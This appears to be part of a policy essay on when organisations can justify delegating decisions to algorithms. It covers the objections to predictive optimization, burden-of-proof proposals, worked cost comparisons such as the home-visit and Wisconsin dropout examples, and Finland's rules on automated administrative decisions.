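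Wang and colleagues read 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 uses of predictive optimization, and studied eight of them closely, including the hiring tool HireVue, COMPAS, and the tool that Allegheny County uses to screen reports of child neglect. They arrived at seven objections that a delegator would have to answer.

Their opening example is a fictional state, West Dakota, that lets teenagers drive at 16 if they pass a driving test. The state then abolishes the age limit and adds a risk evaluation, in which a statistical model predicts whether the applicant will have an accident in the next year. It expects teenage accidents to fall by 15% while the number of licensed teenagers rises by 10%. Those figures are hard to object to, and accidents do fall at first.

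Then teenagers who passed the evaluation start to think of themselves as safe drivers and take more risks, which wipes out the gains. This illustrates the first objection, that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Acting on a prediction can change what happens next. A judge who sets high bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend may make reoffending more likely. A prediction also doesn't identify what would help. A college might correctly predict that two students will drop out, one because she is failing and the other because he is moving to a different city, but tutoring would only help the first. Zezulka and Genin (2025) argue that people who allocate social goods should usually estimate what would happen under each possible choice, which is harder than predicting what will happen.

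The second objection is that a tool may predict the wrong target, as when the employer used managers' ratings in place of skill. Accidents are rare, so West Dakota's developers used speeding violations instead. A tool from the health company Optum was meant to find patients with the greatest medical needs, but it predicted healthcare costs. Patients who struggle to get care can have low costs even when they are very ill. More data wouldn't fix this, because the tool would only get better at predicting costs.

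The third is that the people in the training data differ from the people the tool will judge. West Dakota had no data on drivers under 16. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for deciding whether to detain defendants before trial, used 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. But in some places that use the tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its risk thresholds led courts to detain too many people.

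Nobody can predict some social outcomes well, whatever method they use. COMPAS, which estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, had access to 137 pieces of information about each defendant, yet a simple model with two did almost as well. Developers may also overstate how well their tools work. Epic, a health software company, claimed that its tool for predicting sepsis had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. After hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool, a 2021 study measured its AUC at 0.63.

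The fifth objection concerns errors that fall more heavily on some groups, and here the obstacle is partly arithmetical. Suppose 50 out of 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 out of 100 in group B. A tool rates everyone as high or low risk. In both groups, 60% of the people it rates high go on to reoffend, and 10% of those it rates low, so a rating means the same thing whoever receives it. For the totals to come out right, the tool must rate 80 people in group A as high risk and 20 in group B:

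| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk | 80 | 20 |
| Rated high risk but won't reoffend | 32 of 50 (64%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Rated low risk but will reoffend | 2 of 50 (4%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

People in group A who would not reoffend are over six times as likely to get a high rating as those in the other group. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the tool makes mistakes, its developers can't equalise the rates of wrongly high and wrongly low ratings while keeping the meaning of a rating the same for both groups. Somebody has to choose which kind of fairness to give up. Wang and colleagues call that a political choice, and say that developers who advertise a fair tool rarely explain which one they made. The same constraint applies to human judges, who are not usually asked to publish their error rates for each group.

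The sixth objection is that giving people a proper right to challenge decisions reduces the savings from delegating. A teenager who fails West Dakota's evaluation can appeal, but nobody can tell her the basis for the decision. To fix that, the state would have to explain its data and model to her and pay staff to reconsider her case. None of the eight tools seemed to give people an adequate way to contest a decision.

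The last is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people have a reason to influence it. In the fictional West Dakota, families move to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores. A real proposal would have allocated donor kidneys partly by how long each patient would live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed younger would have been more likely to get one, and the scheme failed partly because this gave people with kidney disease less reason to look after themselves.

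Wang and colleagues found some evidence for each of seven objections against each of eight tools. In more than half of these 56 pairings, the evidence was partial or circumstantial, including all seven for Velogica, a life insurance tool. They attribute this partly to secretive companies and a lack of research, which is plausible, but secrecy isn't evidence of a flaw. They also chose the tools for their serious consequences, wide use and available documentation, so these aren't a random sample. And each objection is a matter of degree, so a tool can be limited in what it predicts and still predict better than the clerk it replaces. The study makes a good case for considering these objections to any new tool, but it doesn't show that every such tool does more harm than good.

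The rubric has 27 questions, with two to five for each objection. *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, a summary for general readers, suggests that campaigners use the rubric to challenge a tool and developers use it to find common problems in their own tools. West Dakota, for instance, would have had to defend using speeding violations as a measure of danger before it issued a licence on that basis.

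The paper's central claim changed between versions. The abstract of the February 2023 draft called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", while the abstract published in 2024 says the concerns "cause it to fail on its own terms". The later claim doesn't depend on a theory of legitimacy, because it only holds developers to their own promises of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Both versions put the burden on developers to prove that their tools aren't harmful, and the project's website still calls these systems "illegitimate by default" unless the developer can justify them.

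How much a delegator has to prove depends on what the system is used for. Wang and colleagues would require little justification from a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday and sends them advertisements. They would require more from a government than from a firm, and more where people can't go elsewhere, where the consequences are severe, or where the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity.

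### Unlawful until proven otherwise

In *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), the lawyers Malgieri and Pasquale propose writing that burden into law through "unlawfulness by default". Authorities now tend to presume that a company's AI is legal and investigate when they suspect otherwise. Under the proposal, a developer would assess its system's risks before launch and would need a regulator's approval if they were high. The 2023 article turns this into a licence, which a company would get only by showing that its system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable.

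Malgieri and Pasquale argue for acting before launch because companies can treat small fines as a cost of doing business, regulators lack the staff to chase every problem, and money can't make up for some harms. Banning a system later can also hurt people. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika, a companion chatbot, which distressed many users who had come to depend on it. They think the authority was right, but that if the company had been required to prove safety first, the authority would not have had to choose between the harm of allowing the chatbot and the harm of restricting it.

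They also distinguish justifying a system from explaining it. An explanation describes how the system reaches its results, and a justification shows that those results are lawful and fair. They base the content of a justification on the principles of EU data protection law. For example, an employer that says it wants the worthiest candidate can't justify collecting data on applicants' fertility or marital status, because that purpose doesn't require it. Even a perfect explanation of how the tool used the data wouldn't justify collecting it.

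The main weakness of a licence as a justification for delegating is that it is granted to the developer, not the delegator. The vendor of a personality test may be able to prove that the test is secure and accurate, but not that a particular company needs it to choose apprentices, or that the company's managers will read the applications it marks red. Similarly, a doctor still needs a reason to prescribe a licensed drug to a particular patient. A delegator could cite a licence as useful evidence, but would have to supply the rest of the justification. The proposal is also meant to cover only the most troubling practices of the largest companies at first, and one threshold the article suggests is that a system affects over a million people.

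Public agencies have more to justify, according to Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron's *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), because their legitimacy rests on their expertise, their discretion and their ability to adapt policy to changing circumstances. An agency that hands its judgement to software it can't explain gives up much of the reason it was given power. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) summarises what Calo and Citron think is lost: people can't see why they were refused, rules change when someone updates a model rather than after public comment, and the records are too thin for a court to review.

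This argument is strongest when automation leaves an agency knowing less about its own decisions. It is weaker if the software adds expertise that the agency never had and staff can still give reasons for what they do. Abiri goes further, arguing that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy, because legitimacy depends on whether people recognise power as rightful. That is quite plausible as a prediction about politics. But people sometimes accept bad systems and reject good ones, so public acceptance can't replace the evidence that Green requires at the first stage.

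### Who should have to prove what?

All of these proposals put the burden of proof on the delegator or the developer. An obvious objection is that the people already making the decisions don't bear this burden. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, compared judges' bail decisions with a machine's predictions. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, cites it as evidence that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges. If a new tool must meet a high standard and the existing process doesn't have to meet any, defendants may continue to be harmed by the worse of the two.

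Johnson and Zhang (2022), in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, make a similar point about programmes that help people. They ask what an agency would use if it didn't use an algorithm. In American social policy the answer is usually a set of categories, such as having a low income, being over a certain age or having served in the armed forces. Their cases, according to Georgetown McCourt School, are the waiting lists for housing vouchers and the formulas for distributing school funding, both of which ration scarce resources. Wang and colleagues relay Johnson and Zhang's criticisms of this approach. Policymakers seldom say precisely what the categories are for, and well-organised groups lobby to have their own added. Income thresholds exclude families who earn only slightly more than those who qualify, and hardly anyone checks whether the policy works.

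Legal scholars have also defended automation. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr's *Regulating by Robot* (2017), according to Abiri, sets out conditions under which agencies could use machine learning and still give reasons and allow review. This answers Calo and Citron more than it answers Wang and colleagues, since a lawful tool may still predict the wrong thing.

Defenders of a heavy burden have replies to most of these objections. One objection is that humans are black boxes too. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* replies that a tool should be compared with an institution rather than with one person. Companies and agencies rarely let one person hire or lend on instinct. They have procedures, records and appeals, and they require reasons because individual people are biased and hard to read. If a tool replaces that whole arrangement, showing that it decides better than the average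 clerk isn't enough to justify using it.

Wang and colleagues add that categories needn't be crude or untested, since a well-designed formula that staff can work out by hand often predicts about as well as machine learning. Categories can also reflect reasons other than risk. American officials gave health workers early COVID-19 vaccinations partly because of the danger they faced and partly because people felt the workers had earned it. Everyone could understand and debate that rule much more easily than they could have a personal risk score.

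In an earlier paper, Kleinberg and colleagues argued that some policy problems need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella just needs to know if it will rain, because taking the umbrella won't affect the weather. Their main example was hip and knee replacements, which are largely wasted on patients who die within a year. They estimated that reallocating the operations of the riskiest 10% of patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone operations for 38,533 people who would have survived.

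Wang and colleagues object that nearly 80% of those decisions would be mistakes. But the postponements have to be weighed against the benefit to other patients who need the operations and would get them instead, so this objection is weaker than it sounds. Their stronger objection is that patients in the riskiest group have about a one in five chance of dying within the year, and some of them would accept those odds to walk without pain. A prediction of death doesn't measure what the operation is worth to the patient. Deciding who gets the operation therefore isn't an umbrella problem, and Wang and colleagues say they have never found a real one.

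Much of this disagreement comes from confusing the question of who must produce the evidence with the question of how good it must be. The delegator is the obvious party to produce it, because it has the data, can run a trial, and can postpone the launch if the results are bad, while a rejected applicant can do none of these things.

Critics of a heavy burden of proof have a point about how good the evidence must be. Malgieri and Pasquale would require proof that a system is "not unfair, not inaccurate". If that meant no errors at all, no tool or human process would pass. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 100 claimants in every 1,000, and a tool would wrongly refuse 60. A regulator that insisted on zero errors would leave 40 more people without help. But if appeals correct half of the caseworkers' mistakes and none of the tool's, 50 people lose out under the caseworkers and 60 under the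 tool. A comparative standard is more reasonable than requiring no errors, but the comparison has to cover the whole process, including appeals.

*Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) takes roughly this view, treating introducing such a system as a policy change that should be judged against what the bureaucracy would otherwise do. *A Baseline that Matters* proposes categorical rules as the benchmark for social policy.

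It makes more sense to put the burden of justification on whoever has power over the people affected than simply on whoever wants a change. Otherwise, a pilot that nobody switched off would become harder to challenge the longer it ran, because removing it would by then be the change. The burden applies both to an agency that uses a scoring tool and to one whose caseworkers refuse one claimant in ten by mistake. Johnson and Zhang are right that the second agency usually gets too little scrutiny, but that is a reason to question both agencies rather than to excuse the first.

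### Do language models change what is suitable?

Green's grid depends on his premise that algorithms can't weigh circumstances nobody foresaw. He concludes that algorithms suit decisions that fixed rules can settle, such as whether an income is below a threshold, but not decisions that require applying open-ended standards, such as whether a claimant had a reasonable excuse.

This was a fair description of the systems he was writing about. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of an automated home care assessment that had a field for foot problems. An assessor recorded that one person had none because the person was an amputee. The system had no way to record the amputation, which was the relevant fact.

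A language model in 2026 can read the assessor's notes and identify the problem. It can also read a letter giving an excuse that no form lists, apply the "reasonable excuse" standard to it and give its reasons. The premise is therefore out of date as a claim about what software can do. Caputo already considers giving advanced AI open-ended tasks in governing AI itself, such as proposing the thresholds at which a developer must run comprehensive risk evaluations. He borrows the conditions for doing so from American administrative law, including a limited purpose with a clear guiding principle, stated reasons, a record and public participation. His paper is an argument by analogy and reports no experiment, so it can't show that models meet those conditions.

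Flexibility also has drawbacks. Rule-bound software gives two people with the same facts the same answer. With a language model, one of them might do better because she writes a more persuasive letter, which brings back the inconsistency that automation was supposed to remove. The reasons a model writes may also differ from what produced its answer. Caputo notes that American agencies must give their true reasons for acting and may not invent plausible ones afterwards. He hopes that techniques for examining a model's internal workings could eventually give more assurance than we get from human officials, but a delegator would have to show that they do so for the model it uses.

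Decisions about reasonable excuses are also harder to test. An auditor can work out whether someone meets an income threshold, but experienced officials disagree about which excuses are reasonable. A test would therefore mostly measure the system's agreement with particular officials, just as the audit of the apprentice tool measured agreement with managers.

A justification must also address who is entitled to decide. When a legislature writes "reasonable excuse" into a law, it leaves somebody to choose between competing aims, and a model doesn't gain the right to make that choice by being good at it. This matters more for some decisions than for others. A library could reasonably let a language model waive late fees for anyone with a good excuse, as long as a librarian hears appeals. Deciding whether to take a child from her parents also involves applying a standard, but it would take far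 more than a good test result to justify letting a model make that decision. Green's "need for discretion" therefore covers both whether a system can handle unforeseen cases and whether a person should judge them. Language models have changed the answer to the first question much more than the answer to the second.

### The claims a full justification makes

No single proposal covers everything a justification must show. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) sets a minimum of validity, value alignment and reliability, but a tool could meet all three even if nobody had the authority to adopt it. Moon and Guha (2026) look beyond the model to the design of prioritisation, including how a public body sets ranks and weights. A council's tool might estimate danger perfectly and still rank repairs badly if the council gives danger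 too little weight.

Combining these demands with the earlier ones gives seven claims. The delegator needs all of them, because strength in one doesn't make up for the absence of another: an accurate tool with no legal basis is still unlawful, and a lawful tool that predicts nothing is still useless. The detail should grow with the stakes, so the library's justification might fit on a page. For the employer that scores apprentices, the claims would look like this:

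| Claim | What the delegator must show | In the apprentice case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | The law allows this use, and the person who approved it had the power to do so | A named director approved the scoring and the rejections that follow from it |
| Purpose | The delegation serves a stated and acceptable goal | The company wants capable apprentices, and isn't only trying to shrink the pile |
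| Suitability | A system of this kind can make this decision, and a person doesn't need to | A score can reflect what the job requires without ignoring unusual candidates |
| Validity | The system measures or predicts the right thing for the people it will judge | Scores track skill at the work among all applicants, not only among those hired before |
| Advantage over alternatives | Delegating does better than realistic other options, counting all the costs | The tool loses fewer good candidates than extra readers or a simple written rule would |
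| Working safeguards | Tests show that the planned checks work with the actual staff and workload, and a stop condition is in place | Managers catch wrong red scores in the minutes they really have for each candidate |
| Means of challenge | People can learn the reasons, correct the facts and get a decision changed, and a forum can question the delegation itself | A rejected candidate can have a person reconsider her answers, and a regulator can ask why the company scores personality at all |

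## How can one tell whether delegating beats the alternatives?

An organisation that says delegating is better has to name the alternative it is judging the system against, called the comparator. The easiest comparator to pick is whatever staff do now.

Current practice can be very easy to beat. Suppose a city sends caseworkers to households that may need help with food, heating or rent, and visits them in the order their names came in. Almost any other method would improve on that, including a rule such as "go first to households two months behind with the rent". If the city compares a machine learning model only with the existing list, it will credit the model with gains that such a rule could have produced. To justify the model, the city has to compare it with the best alternative it could realistically adopt for the same money. It should also keep current practice in the comparison, in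 case that turns out to be best.

*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an organisation can also improve results by serving everyone, serving more people or offering more effective help. The best alternative may be one of these rather than another way of choosing people. To know what it could afford instead, the organisation needs the system's "total cost of ownership", which covers designing, building, evaluating and maintaining it (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*). A city that counts only the vendor's licence fee will underestimate how many caseworkers it could have hired for the same money.

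A delegator can't test every alternative, and some may not be available. For example, a department with a grant that it may spend only on software can honestly say that it couldn't have hired staff. Whoever attached that condition to the grant made part of the decision to delegate, and should answer for preferring software to staff.

### Five hundred home visits

Suppose the city can afford 500 home visits a year. If caseworkers follow a simple rule, 20% of their visits reach a household in need, so they find 100 such households. If they follow a model, 30% do, and they find 150. The model looks like a clear success because caseworkers find 50 more households with the same number of visits.

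But the money spent on the model would pay for 400 more visits. The city could then make 900 visits under the simple rule and find 180 households, 30 more than with the model.

To find the break-even point, let *x* be the number of extra visits that the model's cost would buy. The two options find the same number of households when

0.20 × (500 + *x*) = 0.30 × 500

This gives 500 + *x* = 750, so *x* = 250. The model is the better buy if it costs less than 250 extra visits. If it costs more, the city should pay for the visits instead. The break-even point grows with the size of the programme. A city that makes 5,000 visits a year would break even at 2,500 extra visits, so the same model at the same price would be much better value there.

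This calculation assumes, among other things, that the extra visits succeed as often as the first 500, although a sensible rule puts the most obvious cases first. But the city needs only 50 more households from the 400 extra visits to match the model, so the advantage would disappear only if the success rate on those visits fell to 12.5%.

The calculation also holds only if the city can find the caseworkers and compares the costs of both options over the same period. Suppose the model costs as much as 400 visits in its first year but only 100 in each of the next two. The average is 200 visits a year, which is below the break-even point, so the model is the better choice over three years.

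Finally, the city has treated every household it finds as equally important and every unnecessary visit as harmless, and it has accepted both success rates without checking them.

### The prediction-access ratio

Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, worked out when results like the city's should occur in general. He compares two ways of improving a programme, using what he calls the prediction-access ratio:

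prediction-access ratio = gain from serving more people ÷ gain from predicting better

In the city's case, 400 more visits would find 80 more households and the model would find 50 more, so the ratio is 80 ÷ 50 = 1.6. Both options cost the same, so the visits are the better choice if the ratio is above 1. If the visits cost twice as much as the model, the ratio would have to be above 2 to justify them, so the city should buy the model.

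Perdomo calculates the ratio for small improvements in some standard statistical models. In the simplest, the benefit of being served follows a bell curve across the population, and the ratio is roughly γ/α. α is the share of the population that the programme can serve, and γ is the square root of the share of the variation in benefit that the predictor explains. For example, if a predictor explains 4% of the variation, γ is 0.2. If the programme can serve 2% of people, the ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.02 = 10, so serving slightly more people is worth about ten times as much as an equally small improvement in prediction. If the programme could serve 40% of people, the ratio would be 0.5.

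If most people would benefit from a programme that reaches very few of them, many good candidates remain, so helping two people does more good than working out which of the two would benefit slightly more. Perdomo limits this result to programmes that provide something good, where the costs are known and the benefit itself can be predicted. It therefore doesn't apply to decisions about whom to detain before trial, where choosing the wrong person does harm.

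Many agencies want to find the people who are worst off, even if others would benefit more. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) adapts the ratio to that aim. The paper measures a programme's value by the share of the worst-off group that the programme screens. The ratio compares the increase in that share from screening more people with the increase from using a predictor that explains more of the variation in outcomes.

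The paper calls prediction a "first and last-mile effort" because better prediction helps a lot when an agency starts with no information or when its system is already nearly perfect. In between, the paper's mathematical model favours screening more people. The ratio of the benefit of screening more people to the benefit of better prediction is at least 1 whenever the predictor explains between 15% and 85% of the variation and the agency can't yet screen as many people as there are in the target group.

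They then tested this on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. About 15% of periods of unemployment lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. Their best model explained only 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. An office that screened the 10% of jobseekers with the highest predicted risk would find 28% of the long-term unemployed, and one that screened 25% would find 56%. A decision tree small enough to print on one sheet of paper did almost as well, with a value 1% to 8% lower. An office could make up that loss by screening a few more people.

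A ratio above 1 doesn't always mean that expanding screening is the better investment, because screening one more percentage point of jobseekers may cost far more than explaining one more point of variation. When Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues allowed for a fourfold difference in cost, improving prediction became the better investment in more situations, though very small programmes still gained most from expanding.

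The answer can also depend on how the agency defines success. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, simulated a cash transfer programme using survey data on 4,694 Ethiopian households. Collecting the data to estimate one household's poverty cost $13, and each transfer was worth $100. The simulation started from a typical programme, with data on 20% of households and enough money to pay 5%. If success meant reaching as many households below the poverty line as possible, the programme was already dividing its budget well. If helping poorer households counted for more, it should have spent more on surveys and paid fewer households. The data and costs were the same in both cases, so a delegator that doesn't state its definition of success can get either answer.

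### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

The best real example of such a comparison comes from Wisconsin. In 2012 the state launched the Dropout Early Warning System, which used over 40 pieces of information to estimate each middle school student's chance of finishing high school on time. It labelled students low, moderate or high risk, and the state advised schools to help the high-risk students first.

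Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, examined the system's predictions for about 215,000 students. The predictions ranked students well. Nearly 97% of students labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and under 70% of those labelled high risk. The AUC was 0.80, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

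To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. Two students with nearly the same score are otherwise much alike, but one gets a high-risk label and the other a moderate one. If the high-risk label leads schools to give useful help, the student who gets it should be more likely to graduate. Among 1,888 students close to the cutoff, a high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6, so it may have helped a great deal or not at all. The estimate applies only to students near the cutoff, and it doesn't show what schools would have achieved by spending the money differently.

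The researchers therefore compared two models, one trained on all the available data and the other only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local incomes. From each model's ratings, they selected the 11% of students most at risk, the same share that the state labelled high risk. Of the students selected using the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those selected using the school-based model.

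Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference hardly matters. If tutoring raises a student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, it should do so whether she starts at 61% or 68%, so using either list would produce about the same number of extra graduates. Schools could also use the simpler list to justify smaller classes or better buildings, which can't be targeted at individual students.

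This argument depends on the help working equally well for both groups, which nobody has tested directly. It also depends on the goal, since a state that wanted to find as many future dropouts as possible would have a reason to prefer the full model. Out of every 100 students on each list, 39 on the full model's list would fail to graduate on time, compared with 32 on the school-based list. The school-based list also leaves out struggling students at successful schools. About 10% of students in the test data were missing from it even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating.

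The department that ran the system, Wisconsin DPI, withdrew the scores in October 2023 while it explored tools that would better meet schools' needs.

The Wisconsin result may not hold elsewhere. Its districts are heavily segregated by income and race, so knowing a student's school reveals a lot about her chances. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) summarises a mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues in which choosing individuals beats choosing whole groups only if inequality between groups is low and the budget is high. But targeting individual properties worked better in *Beyond Eviction Prediction* (Mashiat, DiChristofano and colleagues, 2024), which simulated caseworkers going door to door to prevent evictions. With risk scores for individual properties, the caseworkers reached more eviction-prone properties in the same time than by picking neighbourhoods or buildings with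 recent evictions.

*Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) offers two explanations for the conflict. The first is that the cost of each extra visit depends on how close together the risky properties are, which Shirali's model leaves out. The second is that a city that looks very unequal, such as St. Louis, may not be very unequal in the mathematical sense. A delegator therefore can't rely on the findings from Wisconsin or St. Louis and has to make the comparison with its own data.

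### Why an accurate prediction may not help

A prediction can change someone's life only if it changes what somebody does. Raji and colleagues break this process into steps. The system first produces a score, which is the only step that accuracy measures. The organisation then turns the score into a category such as "high risk", a member of staff decides what to do, and the decision affects the person.

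The later steps often go wrong. In a large trial described by Liu and colleagues, caseworkers largely ignored suggestions about which employment programme would help each jobseeker most. Epic's sepsis tool raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients, enough to make staff stop paying attention, and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. But in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising students with the help of data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. Because the trial tested advice and predictions together, it supports the programme as a whole but doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

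Even if staff act on every prediction, the model may be predicting the wrong quantity, such as a household's risk rather than how much a visit would reduce it. Suppose one household has a 90% chance of losing its home without a visit and an 85% chance with one. Another has a 50% chance without a visit and a 20% chance with one. A model that predicts risk ranks the first household higher, even though a visit would lower its risk by only 5 percentage points, compared with 30 for the second.

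Helping the household at greatest risk can still be the right policy. Raji and colleagues note that many people think a society should protect its worst-off members first, and that risk is easier to estimate than benefit. But they object that organisations often make this choice by accident, when they adopt a tool that somebody else built. For example, many American communities rank homeless people with the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that measures how vulnerable people are, not how much housing support would help them. Communities adopted it after the federal government required them to have a formal way of setting priorities.

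Finding more households with problems might not leave the city any better off, even if the model were free. Suppose the model finds households with deeper problems, so that a visit solves the problem for only a third of them, compared with half of those found by the simple rule. With 500 visits, the model would find 150 households with problems and the rule would find 100, but the visits would help 50 households either way (150 × 1/3 = 100 × 1/2 = 50).

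### How would the city know the success rates?

The city also needs evidence for its 20% and 30%. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* provides a useful five-part set of questions. The organisation first describes the decision. It then checks whether it is measuring the right thing, whether each piece of information has a plausible link to the outcome, and whether the results will hold for the people and period in question. Finally, it weighs any problems against other considerations, such as efficiency.

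A good first step is to identify what the decision-maker would most want to know about the future. A child welfare agency would probably want to know whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. Its records don't show this. They show whether someone reported the family again, which can happen without any harm and happens more often to poor families and families of colour than to other families at the same risk. For families the agency investigated, they also show whether it removed a child from home. The less closely these records match actual harm, the less a tool's accuracy in predicting them shows about how well it predicts harm.

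The city has the same problem. It knows whether a household was in need only if a caseworker visited, and caseworkers chose which households to visit by the old method. A model trained on these records may do well on similar households and badly on people the city has never visited. Caseworkers who know the model flagged a household may also be quicker to record a need there. A pilot could test the 30% figure properly, but until then the city should treat it as an estimate.

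The same paper criticises checklists of steps to complete before release, because using one presupposes that the team will release the system. The city should be able to decide against building a model if neither its records nor any data it could afford to collect can support one.

### What the sum leaves out

The city's calculation counts households found, which leaves out some important considerations. The first is people's rights, since using an accurate model can still be unlawful or unjust. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, gives the example of detaining defendants because a tool predicts they will reoffend. Even if the tool treated every racial group equally, people would still disagree about whether the state may lock someone up for a crime she hasn't committed.

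Narayanan also worries that tools cover up a process that doesn't work. If the city's caseworkers have no food or money to offer, a better list of households to visit is a distraction. He admits that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay larger reforms, so his concern is a reason for the city to look at the whole service but not to reject every tool.

Some mistakes can also do more harm than others. With the simple rule and 900 visits, 720 visits would go to households that didn't need one. With the model and 500 visits, 350 would. The rule finds 30 more households in need but leads to 370 more unnecessary visits. That is a good trade if an unnecessary visit is a short, friendly conversation, but it may not be if the visit could start an investigation into someone's parenting. The two options are equal when about 12 unnecessary visits do as much harm as one useful visit does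 good. If unnecessary visits are more harmful than that, the model is better, even though it costs more than the break-even price.

Caseworkers who follow a ranking for years may forget how to spot a household in trouble, and new recruits may never learn. The city would later miss that skill, and its loss would also distort later comparisons, since the model would look better as the caseworkers got worse. The city could let caseworkers choose 50 of the 500 visits themselves. If 20% of their choices succeed, compared with 30% of the model's, there would be five fewer successful visits a year. That is a modest loss for preserving the skill and continuing to measure it.

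Refusing to delegate can also do harm, and that harm is easier to overlook. Suppose the model's price fell to that of 100 visits. The simple rule would then find 120 households and the model 150, so every year of delay would leave 30 more households without help. They would have little reason to complain, because they wouldn't know that the city could have found them. Waiting for a more accurate model can do just as much harm. In the mathematical model in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025), acting early on rougher predictions can be better when inequality is high or the budget is large.

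### When a new model changes the answer

A comparison can go out of date quickly. Perdomo argues that the main way to improve predictions about people is to collect more information about them, because a cleverer algorithm can't find a signal that the data don't contain. A language model can read years of case notes that older systems couldn't use, which gives the city new information without a new survey. It may also be much cheaper than a vendor's custom model.

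New models can also improve the alternatives. The city's analysts could use one to search old records for a better simple rule, then apply that rule without any AI. This is realistic in some services. In the German employment data, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found that a person's past dealings with the employment agency provided most of the benefit of prediction, so a simple rule based on that history might be enough.

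The city's result changes as follows:

| What changes | Households found with the simple rule | Households found with the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 180 | 150 |
| The model succeeds on 40% of visits | 180 | 200 |
| The model costs only 200 visits | 140 | 150 |
| The simple rule succeeds on 25% of visits | 225 | 150 |
| The rule succeeds on 25% and the model on 40% | 225 | 200 |

A model can also get worse after the city has bought it. If households start using chatbots to write their letters requesting visits, the wording may reveal less about who is in trouble. A vendor's update could lower the success rate for the city's households even if it improved the model's average performance elsewhere.

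The city should therefore record the break-even figure with its decision. If it rejected the model because the model cost as much as 400 visits, a later offer at the price of 200 visits is a good reason to reconsider. If it accepted the model, finding a better simple rule is also a good reason to reconsider.

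## How do Finland and Canada make officials give reasons for automating?

A city could skip that comparison and never record why it chose the model, unless it was required to. Finland and Canada both require public bodies to publish reasons before certain systems go into use. A Finnish authority must show that the law allows it to automate. A Canadian federal department must also say why it wants to automate and whether it considered doing the work another way, although a poor answer doesn't stop it from going ahead.

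### How Finland got its rules

Finnish authorities automated decisions for years before any general law provided for it. According to TemaNord (2024), a Nordic Council of Ministers report on digital administration, the tax authority and Kela, the social security agency, introduced these systems gradually to save work and money. They seem to have reasoned that the technology was available and nothing prohibited it.

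In 2018 Finland's Parliamentary Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the tax authority and found that its automated decisions had no legal basis. The Chancellor of Justice, who also supervises the authorities, raised similar concerns about Kela. Finnish officials are personally liable, under both criminal and civil law, for how they carry out public tasks, and one concern was that it was hard to say who was liable for a decision that no official had made.

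Finland's parliament responded with two acts that took effect on 1 May 2023. *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (Finlex, 2023) amends the Administrative Procedure Act by adding sections 53e to 53g, which define what an authority may automate. *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (Finlex, 2023) amends the Information Management Act by adding chapter 6a, which sets out what the authority must do before and after it automates.

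The second act also covered systems already in use. An authority that wanted to keep one had 18 months to issue a deployment decision, which is a reasoned and published official decision to automate. The decision had to include the date the authority began using the system, if known. This is a good remedy for delegation that nobody decided on, because after the deadline an authority could no longer justify a system by saying it had always been there.

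### What a Finnish authority may automate

Section 53e applies when software makes the decision that concludes a case and no person reviews and approves it. An authority may automate a decision in this way only if nothing in the case requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. Suppose a benefit is open to people under 25 who left their last job for a good reason. Software can work out an applicant's age from her date of birth, but an official would have to decide whether her reason was good and could then leave the rest to the software.

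The software must follow processing rules that people wrote in advance. TemaNord concludes from the government's bill that this requirement allows only rule-based systems and excludes machine learning. An authority therefore can't use predictive optimization for a fully automated decision, however accurate the predictions are, or let a language model decide who has a good reason for leaving a job.

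Someone still has to judge which matters need case-by-case consideration. TemaNord calls this "meta-consideration" and points out that it also involves discretion. An official now exercises that discretion once, for thousands of future cases.

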